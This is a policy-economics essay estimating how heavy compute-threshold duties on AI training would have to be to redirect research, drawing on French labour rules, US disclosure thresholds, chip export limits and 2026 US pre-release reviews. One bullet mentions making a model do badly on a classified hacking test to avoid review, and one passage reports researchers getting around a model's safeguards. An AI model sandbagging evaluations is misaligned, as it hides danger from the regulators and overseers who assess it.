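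In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. France has unusually many firms with 49 employees, unusually few with slightly more, and fewer larger firms than the pattern among small firms would predict. The excess at 49 reflects the cost of crossing the threshold of 50 employees, while the shortage of larger firms reflects costs that keep growing with each extra employee. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties imposed at the threshold act like a 2.3% tax on labour.

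The sudden cost at the threshold is small. They estimate that hiring the 50th worker costs a firm about 21% of one worker's yearly wage, or 0.4% of its payroll, and that each further worker adds 2.3% of a wage. Yet 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47. In their model, a firm that crosses the threshold goes straight to about 59 employees, because a smaller increase would not be worth the duties.

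Firms just below the threshold also found substitutes for hiring. Their employees worked about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650, and the firms invested more per worker. Firms that belong to no larger group bunch below the threshold too, so most of the bunching can't be explained by firms splitting into, for example, two companies of 25 people.

Some firms may have misreported their size. The bunching is weaker in social security records, which some economists consider harder to manipulate, although those records measure employment less precisely. AI developers can legally do something similar, because the European Commission lets them choose how to estimate their training compute.

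### Fewer patents or different ones?

Regulations that start at a certain number of employees can discourage research, because a firm with a successful new product usually needs more people to make and sell it. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen tested this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), using the patents of 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with at least one patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly.

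It seems unlikely that the dip arises because the firms that settle at 49 employees are less inventive to begin with, since Garicano and colleagues found that firms just below the threshold were unusually productive for their size. Aghion and colleagues also ran a stronger test, using changes in foreign demand that the firms did not cause. They recorded which products each firm exported and to which countries, then measured how much those countries' imports of the same products from the rest of the world grew. A firm that already sold cars to China, for example, gained from China's car boom whatever its own plans were.

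On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. The response was much weaker among firms that had 45 to 49 employees when demand rose. It was still much weaker when Aghion and colleagues allowed each firm its own trend in patenting, so lasting differences between firms are a less likely explanation.

They also estimated the effect on the whole economy. Above the threshold, patents increase with firm size at only 94.9% of the rate below it. In their model, a tax that takes a share τ of profit multiplies a firm's innovation by (1 − τ)^2, so:

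(1 − τ)^2 = 0.949, which gives τ ≈ 2.6%

They calculate that a profit tax of this size reduces innovation in France by 5.7%. The estimate is quite uncertain, with the middle half of their simulated results running from 1% to 10.5%.

Most of this loss comes from firms above the threshold, not from firms avoiding it. In the model, every firm above the threshold innovates about 5% less because the duties take a share of what it earns from new products. If the duties were a fixed cost, innovation would still dip just below 50 employees, but a firm with 500 employees would have the same reason to innovate as it would without them. The compliance burden on AI developers is largely fixed, apart from delay, so the 5.7% should not be applied to them.

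Aghion and colleagues repeated the tests on separate groups of patents to find out whether firms were also doing a different kind of research. If the rules only reduced research, every group should shrink by about the same proportion, but if they also changed its direction, some groups should hold steady or grow while others shrink.

They first separated radical inventions from incremental ones. A small improvement might take a firm from 49 employees to 51, bringing all the duties for little extra profit. A breakthrough might take it to 80, where the profit easily covers the cost of the duties. A firm just below the threshold therefore has more reason to give up small improvements than ambitious projects.

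Aghion and colleagues counted a patent as radical if it was among the 10% most cited in its field and year. The dip below 50 employees is clear for the other 90% of patents but barely visible for the radical ones. They also used software to measure how far each patent's wording differed from that of earlier patents in its field, and found the same pattern. The two measures are only weakly correlated, so it is reassuring that their results agree. However, highly cited patents are rare, so the test could miss a moderate fall among them.

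The results for automation are closer to a change in research direction. When demand grew, firms just below the threshold were less likely than other firms to respond with ordinary patents but more likely to respond with automation patents. Automation could let them produce more without hiring.

### US companies just below a disclosure threshold

Several US rules for listed companies depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) studied three of these thresholds. Companies below $25 million could publish less detailed reports. Those below $75 million were exempt from the requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that an outside auditor check their internal financial controls. Starting in 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million received a package of exemptions.

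Ewens and colleagues worked out the cost of these duties from how far companies would go to avoid them:

1. They compared the distribution of public float in years when a threshold applied with the distribution in years when it did not. The excess of companies below the threshold shows how many were avoiding it.
2. They used this excess to find the marginal company, which was indifferent between complying and staying below. If A is the area between the two cumulative distributions and f is the usual density of companies at the threshold, then A is roughly a triangle with base d and height f × d. The marginal company's float would therefore have been d = √(2A/f) above the threshold. They increased this distance to allow for companies that could not control their float.
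3. They looked at how companies reduced their float. Most paid out more money to shareholders and replaced it with debt.
4. They took a formula for the cost of carrying too much debt from earlier research and applied it to the marginal company. Since that company was indifferent, complying must have cost it the same amount.

At the $75 million threshold, for example, the marginal company would otherwise have had a float of $95 million. To stay below, it had to raise debt's share of its financing by 10.8 percentage points, which cost about $122,000 a year. Because the marginal company is indifferent between staying below and taking on the duties, the duties must have the same net cost to it, counting any harm from disclosing secrets and subtracting benefits such as cheaper capital.

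| Threshold | Marginal company's float without the rule | Reduction needed | Yearly cost of the duties | Lasting cost as a share of company value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $27 million | 7% | $26,000 | 0.62% |
| $75 million | $95 million | 21% | $122,000 | 0.73% |
| $700 million | $838 million | 16% | $710,000 | 0.77% |

According to Columbia Business School, where two of the three researchers work, the published version of the study puts the cost near the thresholds at 1.2% to 1.8% of market capitalisation. The estimates in both versions depend on the assumed cost of debt.

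The inferred costs are well below what companies report. In a survey by the US financial regulator, companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 for the internal-control rules, four times the cost inferred for the marginal company. The gap exists partly because the survey leaves out benefits and includes larger companies, but companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to exaggerate. AI developers' statements about their own compliance costs should be read with the same caution.

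Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found a much smaller response at the $75 million threshold. Between 2003 and 2015, the number of observations just below the threshold exceeded the expected 1,121 by 151, or 13%, and almost none of the excess came after 2009. Dharmapala estimates that companies cut their float by at most $1.2 million, while Ewens and colleagues found a cut of $20 million for 2003 to 2007. If the other inputs to Ewens and colleagues’ formula stay the same, a $1.2 million cut implies a compliance cost of only about $600 a year, which is implausibly low for an outside audit.

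Dharmapala explains why such a calculation can mislead. Little bunching may mean that the duties cost little to meet, or that companies find it expensive to adjust their float. Likewise, if few models bunch just below 10^25 FLOP, the duties may be light, or developers may have strong reasons not to shrink a training run.

Ewens and colleagues also checked whether companies changed their operations. When the rules applied, companies below the thresholds had more debt than similar companies above them, but they didn't differ significantly in capital spending or in broader measures of investment that included research and development. However, Dharmapala cites an earlier study that found lower investment among companies staying below $75 million. Still, a company that can avoid a duty by changing its finances has little reason to change its research.

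### Chips designed to fit an export limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence, which it generally refused, to sell China chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

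Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It then made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800, cutting the data speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

Slower connections mainly hinder training on many chips at once, and Chinese developers worked around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. The export limit therefore did influence AI engineering, but at Nvidia's customer, which had to use slower hardware. A developer below a compute threshold faces no such physical constraint.

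In October 2023 the department dropped the data-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. It also limited performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing score of 2,368 was just under one of the new cutoffs, 2,400, and was only about 15% of the H100's. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. The rule did not limit memory speed, which helps a chip run a finished model for users.

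The cutoff Nvidia had designed the H20 around protected the chip for only 18 months. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for chips and supplies it could no longer use. That summer the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, while Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, if the government received 25%. In January 2026 a new rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and limited memory speed.

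Nvidia had a strong reason to keep redesigning its products, since China supplied about $17 billion, or 13%, of its revenue in the year to January 2025. But it also kept improving its main chips, developing the much faster B200 for customers elsewhere while it sold the H20 in China.

### What carries over to AI training

| Case | Burden relative to the firm | Ease of adjusting the measured quantity | Cost or prohibition | Response |
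|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 50-employee rules | About 2.6% of profit | Hard, since the firm must do without workers | Cost that grows with size | Bunching at 49; fewer incremental patents |
| US public-float rules | 0.6% to 0.8% of company value near the thresholds | Fairly easy, by replacing shares with debt | Cost | Bunching; no clear change in research |
| US limits on chips for China | Loss of much of a market worth 13% of revenue | Feasible, but the chip performs worse | Prohibition without a licence | Several chips designed to fit |
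| EU compute threshold | About €3.8 million in the first year (middle estimate) | Easy to resize a run, but the model loses capability | Cost | No clear response in public data |

For smaller developers, the EU burden is similar to the American one relative to company value. Payments of €3.8 million every year would have a present value of about €54 million at a 7% discount rate. That is 0.73% of a company worth €7.4 billion, the same share as for the marginal company at the $75 million float threshold. But some of the €3.8 million is a one-off cost, so later years might be cheaper.

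Small adjustments may also cost about as much in AI as they did for American companies. Reducing float by 21% cost the marginal company 0.73% of its value. In the notch model, with γ = 0.3, reducing a training run by 21% costs about 0.5% of the AI model's value. A developer can make that cut by stopping a run early, without dismissing anyone or turning down orders for years.

The comparison with public float is useful only for developers fairly close to the threshold, who could stay under it with a small cut. A company that replaces shares with debt can sell exactly the same product afterwards, while a developer that cuts a training run by 80% has a noticeably weaker model to sell. Many of these developers close to the threshold would also soon outgrow it, as Michael Ewens expects of listed companies: "You're going to cross that threshold eventually."

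The French patent study is the best evidence that a threshold can affect research, but its results for incremental research may not apply to AI. French firms gave up small improvements because success would have pushed them over 50 employees, whereas a small improvement in training efficiency lets an AI developer build a better model while staying below the threshold. The French automation patents are a closer parallel, since automation reduces a firm's need for employees much as training efficiency reduces a developer's need for compute.

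Even in France, avoidance is clearest among firms within about 10% of the 50-employee threshold. A French firm may also stay near that threshold for many years, while an AI developer can choose a different size for each training run, so a compute threshold is less likely to cause a lasting change of direction.

Nvidia's redesigns are weaker evidence about compute thresholds, because a developer that crosses one can still sell its model if it meets the duties. A closer equivalent would be a company that sold a smaller model in Europe and its best one elsewhere. That would change what European customers could buy, but the company would still have good reason to keep researching larger models.

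## How heavy would duties have to be to redirect research?

Duties tied to a compute threshold would probably have to cost tens of millions of dollars per model at the EU's threshold, or hundreds of millions at the American one, to redirect research. Reports and audits cost far less, but a delay of a month or more can cost that much, and so can a real chance that a regulator will block a release. In June 2026 the US government kept two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks. But it did not choose them for their training compute, so using less would not have prevented the delay.

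### What a delay costs

The basic formula is:

cost of delay = monthly margin from the new model × months lost

The margin is the extra revenue from the new model minus the cost of running it for customers. Only the extra revenue counts because many customers will keep paying for the old model until the new one arrives. The margin excludes salaries and research costs because the developer pays them either way.

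Anthropic's accounts give a rough estimate of what a delay would cost. Nolan reports that its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, an average increase of $1.8 billion in monthly revenue. Suppose new models caused half of that, or $0.9 billion a month. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter. At that margin, the new models added 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ $0.4 billion a month in gross profit, so delaying them by a month would have cost about $400 million.

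Both inputs are uncertain. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its growth came from new models. Sacra, which analyses private companies, calculates that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times spending on compute and infrastructure. The margin would be 42% if all that spending went on serving customers, but Sacra warns that some of it did not.

The length of the delay matters just as much. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a May draft of the order gave the US government up to 90 days with a new model before its release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order says 30. If the whole period were a delay, the cost to a company like Anthropic would be:

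| Delay | New models caused a quarter of the growth | Half | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $90 million | $180 million | $370 million |
| 30 days | $200 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| 90 days | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

The true cost would be lower if the company could test the model during the same weeks, or if its rivals had to wait too. It would be higher if customers switched to a rival in the meantime and stayed.

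If the delay applied only to models above 10^26 FLOP, then by the earlier break-even figures, saving $400 million would justify staying below the threshold for a developer planning a run of up to about five times that size. A developer planning a run of ten times the threshold would need to expect a delay of about two and a half to four and a half months to justify staying below it.

Another way to find the critical delay is to compare it with the model's value over a one-year life. The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly a model's value rises with compute:

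| Planned run, as a multiple of the threshold | Delay that justifies staying below, γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 5× | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10× | 13 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 100× | 27 weeks | 14 weeks |

Leading labs probably have a γ near 0.1, so in this model they are more sensitive to delay than smaller companies. Their models earn a lot compared with the cost of the final run, so each week of delay loses a lot of revenue, while a smaller run would keep most of the value. But a lab whose customers want the best model available could lose far more by shrinking the run than by waiting.

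### California's SB 1047

The vetoed SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to attach heavy duties to a compute threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of over $100 million. Besides the audits and the shutdown capability, it required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could sue, but in the final version the penalties based on training cost applied only if a violation had caused real harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

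The cost test changed what developers could gain by staying below the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold by up to 40% and still been exempt. At current prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so the exemption would depend on the compute threshold alone. A cost test also gives developers a reason to use cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic, which don't reduce the number of operations.

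A separate threshold applied to fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result still counted as a derivative of the original model, so the original developer had some reason to worry about what others might do with an openly released model.

That was one of the critics' main objections. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted in August 2024 that liability for other people's misuse would make developers pull back, and that the shutdown requirement would hurt open-source work because developers would fear losing access to the models they built on. OpenAI predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it covered anyone doing business in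 the state, so developers could not avoid it by moving, and that the $100 million test excluded start-ups. He had also amended the bill so that developers did not need to be able to shut down copies outside their control. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

These predictions were mostly about open release and location, and less about training methods. Governor Newsom came closer to the question of research direction in his veto message. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that focusing on the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

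There is no known official estimate of the bill's full cost to developers, but a rough one is possible. Ten employees at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, and an audit might cost $1 million. A first penalty of 10% of the cost of the training compute would be about $13 million to $23 million at current prices for a model at the threshold, so a 5% chance of one adds about $1 million. If the bill raised the yearly chance of having to pay for a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, that would add another $5 million, though this last figure may be too high because much of that liability already existed under ordinary negligence law.

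The duties cost about $10 million a year in total. For a developer with one new model a year, that would justify shrinking a planned run to stay below the 10^26 threshold if the run was up to about 1.4 or 1.5 times the threshold. Developers might have trimmed a few runs, but a leading lab would hardly have reorganised its research to save $10 million.

The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk could have cost developers much more. With γ = 0.3, losing 4% of a model's expected value is enough to make a developer give up a run at twice the threshold. A 4% chance that the ban would block a release the developer would otherwise have made has the same effect. The ban's effect would therefore have depended largely on how courts interpreted "unreasonable", which they never had to do because the bill was vetoed.

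### Approval before release

Some proposals in Congress would require testing before release. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would make pre-deployment evaluation mandatory for certain models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same report describes a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that the draft includes independent audits.

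The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the proposal tied most directly to compute. It would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day. Taking part is a lighter condition than winning approval, but delays at the department could still hold up a release.

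The minimum penalty of $1 million a day would not deter the largest companies. In the Anthropic example, each day of delay costs about $13 million, so a company that considered only the money would pay the penalty rather than wait. An approval requirement would need a much larger penalty or a court order to make such a company wait.

True approval has two costs, the wait and the chance of refusal. If the wait takes up a share w of the model's year on the market and the regulator refuses with probability q, the developer can expect to lose this share of the model's value:

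w + q × (1 − w)

With a three-month wait and a 5% chance of refusal, the expected loss is 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 29%. If only runs above a compute threshold needed approval, a 29% loss would justify shrinking a planned run to stay below the threshold, even if the run was originally about 14 times the threshold with γ = 0.3, or more than 100 times with γ = 0.1.

This would change research as well as the size of runs. If a developer's preferred run grows fivefold a year, it takes about 20 months to go from the threshold to 14 times the threshold. That is long enough for the developer to train several models and recover the cost of research into getting more out of each operation. Distillation, heavier post-training and longer reasoning when the model is used would become more attractive, as far as the counting rules allowed.

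A fast and predictable regulator would weaken the effect considerably. If approval took two weeks and the regulator refused one model in a hundred, the expected loss would be about 5%. With γ = 0.3, that would be enough to affect runs up to a little over twice the threshold.

### The American regime of 2026

The United States now has something close to approval before release, though no statute requires it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system" and points out that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the measures amount to licensing only in combination.

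The first measure was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence.

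Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The company had released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

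OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, though no order required it to. According to Conner, it received clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Conner reads OpenAI's cooperation as a response to what had just happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the voluntary order as involuntary preapproval in practice. The timing is consistent with Conner's reading, though OpenAI may also have agreed that a limited launch was prudent.

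It is less certain that the government could do this again. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis "novel and uncertain", because someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. But a developer cannot count on a court to act quickly. And when the Commerce Department relaxed the controls on Mythos, Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to adjust them again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

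Under the middle assumption in the delay example, losing a new model for 19 days would cost about $250 million. Anthropic has not published its actual loss, and many customers could switch to its other models, which stayed available. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists similar future action as a risk to its business, including its reputation.

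The review itself may also slow research. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes terms under which developers would store a model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access during the 30 days. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible, which leaves less time to fix problems before the planned date.

### Compute or capability?

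No compute threshold triggered any of this. Under the June order, which includes no compute figure, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. Axios' sources say the August framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term.

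The export controls were narrower still, because the Commerce Department's letter named the two models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release. On either account, the controls depended on the model's reputation for hacking and on trust in its safeguards, so a version trained with a tenth of the compute would have faced the same treatment.

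Even a delay worth hundreds of millions of dollars therefore gives a developer no reason to prefer methods that use less compute. It does give other incentives:

- **Better safeguards.** Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable's launch and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards. Afterwards it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government dedicated research teams and a significant amount of compute. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the company moved the staff before the controls, but it is a clear shift of research effort.
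- **Open release.** The framework excludes open models, so publishing the weights avoids the review. This may not last, since officials have considered including them, as Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports. Few companies would give away their best model to save a month in any case.
- **Coming second.** If "state-of-the-art" means the best at the time, a developer can escape by releasing its model after a rival has released a better one. For a leading lab this would usually cost more than the review.
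- **Weaker hacking skills.** A developer could leave cybersecurity material out of training, or make the model do badly on the test. The first reduces the danger and the second hides it. A classified test makes both harder to aim at.

### The same burden with a different trigger

Suppose a law imposes duties that cost $20 million per model above 10^25 FLOP, and a developer wants to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At current compute prices and with γ = 0.3, stopping at the threshold would cost the developer about $11 million to $19 million in lost profit. This is less than the cost of the duties, so it would stay below the threshold. Changing the trigger can remove that incentive without reducing the duties.

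If the trigger were company revenue alone, the developer would owe the same $20 million whatever it trained, so it would choose the larger run. California and New York get only part of this benefit because they combine the revenue test with a compute threshold, and a large company can still avoid the duties by staying under that threshold. But with a revenue test alone, a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a dangerous model and owe nothing. A company just under the revenue limit would also have a reason to postpone sales, though $20 million is only 4% of the $500 million limit.

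The American case shows that under a **capability** trigger, the amount of compute doesn't matter if the model ends up equally capable. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so a developer must commit to a training run without knowing which duties will follow. Secret criteria make this worse. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs fear rules that the government discusses with only a handful of dominant companies. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A compute screen would again give developers some reason to stay below a threshold, but only to avoid the review.

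Duties that rise gradually would turn the notch into something closer to a tax on compute. If the burden grew evenly from zero at 10^25 FLOP to $20 million at 10^26, each additional 10^25 FLOP would add about $2.2 million to the $13 million to $23 million that the compute itself costs. The developer would trim its run by about 12% to 20%, to between 2.4 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, instead of cutting it by two-thirds. Only runs planned at up to about 14% to 25% above the threshold would be cut back to it.

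A burden that rises gradually with compute has two problems. Many duties, such as writing a safety framework, can't be divided into small parts, so a legislator would have to add duties in steps, starting with notification, then requiring evaluation at a higher level of compute and an outside audit at a still higher one. A gradual burden also raises the price of compute by 10% to 17% for everyone in the range, including developers too far above a single threshold for it to have influenced them. It would prevent large cuts in compute near the threshold but give a much wider group a mild incentive toward efficiency.

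Covering distilled models closes one route around the duties. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The amended Act dropped this rule. At current prices, $5 million buys about 2 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so under such a rule distillation would help a developer avoid the duties only if the distilled model used less compute than that.

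But such a rule could itself redirect research. Training a student model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $8 million to $14 million at current prices, so a $20 million burden would more than double its cost. Developers might abandon useful models of this size or shrink them to get under the $5 million minimum. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily tell whose answers a model learned from, and a developer may accidentally train on another model's writing from the public web. A legislator could limit the damage by raising the minimum or by letting the teacher's evaluation count for the student.

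### Where the boundaries lie

The table assumes fixed duties that apply to every new model above the threshold and that a developer can avoid by using less compute.

| Effect | Burden per model at 10^25 FLOP | Burden per model at 10^26 FLOP | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes almost nothing | Below about $0.5 million | Below about $5 million | The proposed federal reporting rule; SB 53; the low EU estimate |
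| Resizes some runs | $0.5 million to somewhere between $20 million and $80 million | $5 million to somewhere between $200 million and $800 million | The middle EU estimate; SB 1047, apart from the ban on release |
| Would redirect research | Above that | Above that | Approval that takes several months |

To redirect research, duties would have to be at least heavy enough to justify giving up a training run 30% above the threshold. If they are lighter, a developer can usually choose a favourable compute estimate instead of changing the run.

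The upper boundary is the burden that would justify a fivefold cut in training compute. A developer can trim a run by a fifth with the methods it already has, but making up for a fivefold cut takes months or years of improvement in methods, so the developer would have to invest in research. A fivefold cut would also keep a company whose runs grow fivefold a year below the threshold for about a year. The estimate of this boundary spans a wide range because it depends on γ, which the calculation varies from 0.1 to 0.5, and on compute prices, which differ almost twofold between chips.

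By this measure, if a compute threshold triggered a 30-day delay for a company like Anthropic, the delay would fall within the uncertain zone at 10^26 FLOP. The high EU estimate of €22 million barely reaches the uncertain zone at 10^25 FLOP.

Small companies could change direction at a lower burden. For a company with MiniMax's research budget, $14 million a year is a tenth of its spending on R&D compute. For a lab that sells the best model on the market, the boundary could be several times higher than the table suggests. Nobody has observed a burden that depended on training compute and came near the upper boundary, so the estimate of that boundary is based entirely on modeling and could be wrong by more than the ranges allow.
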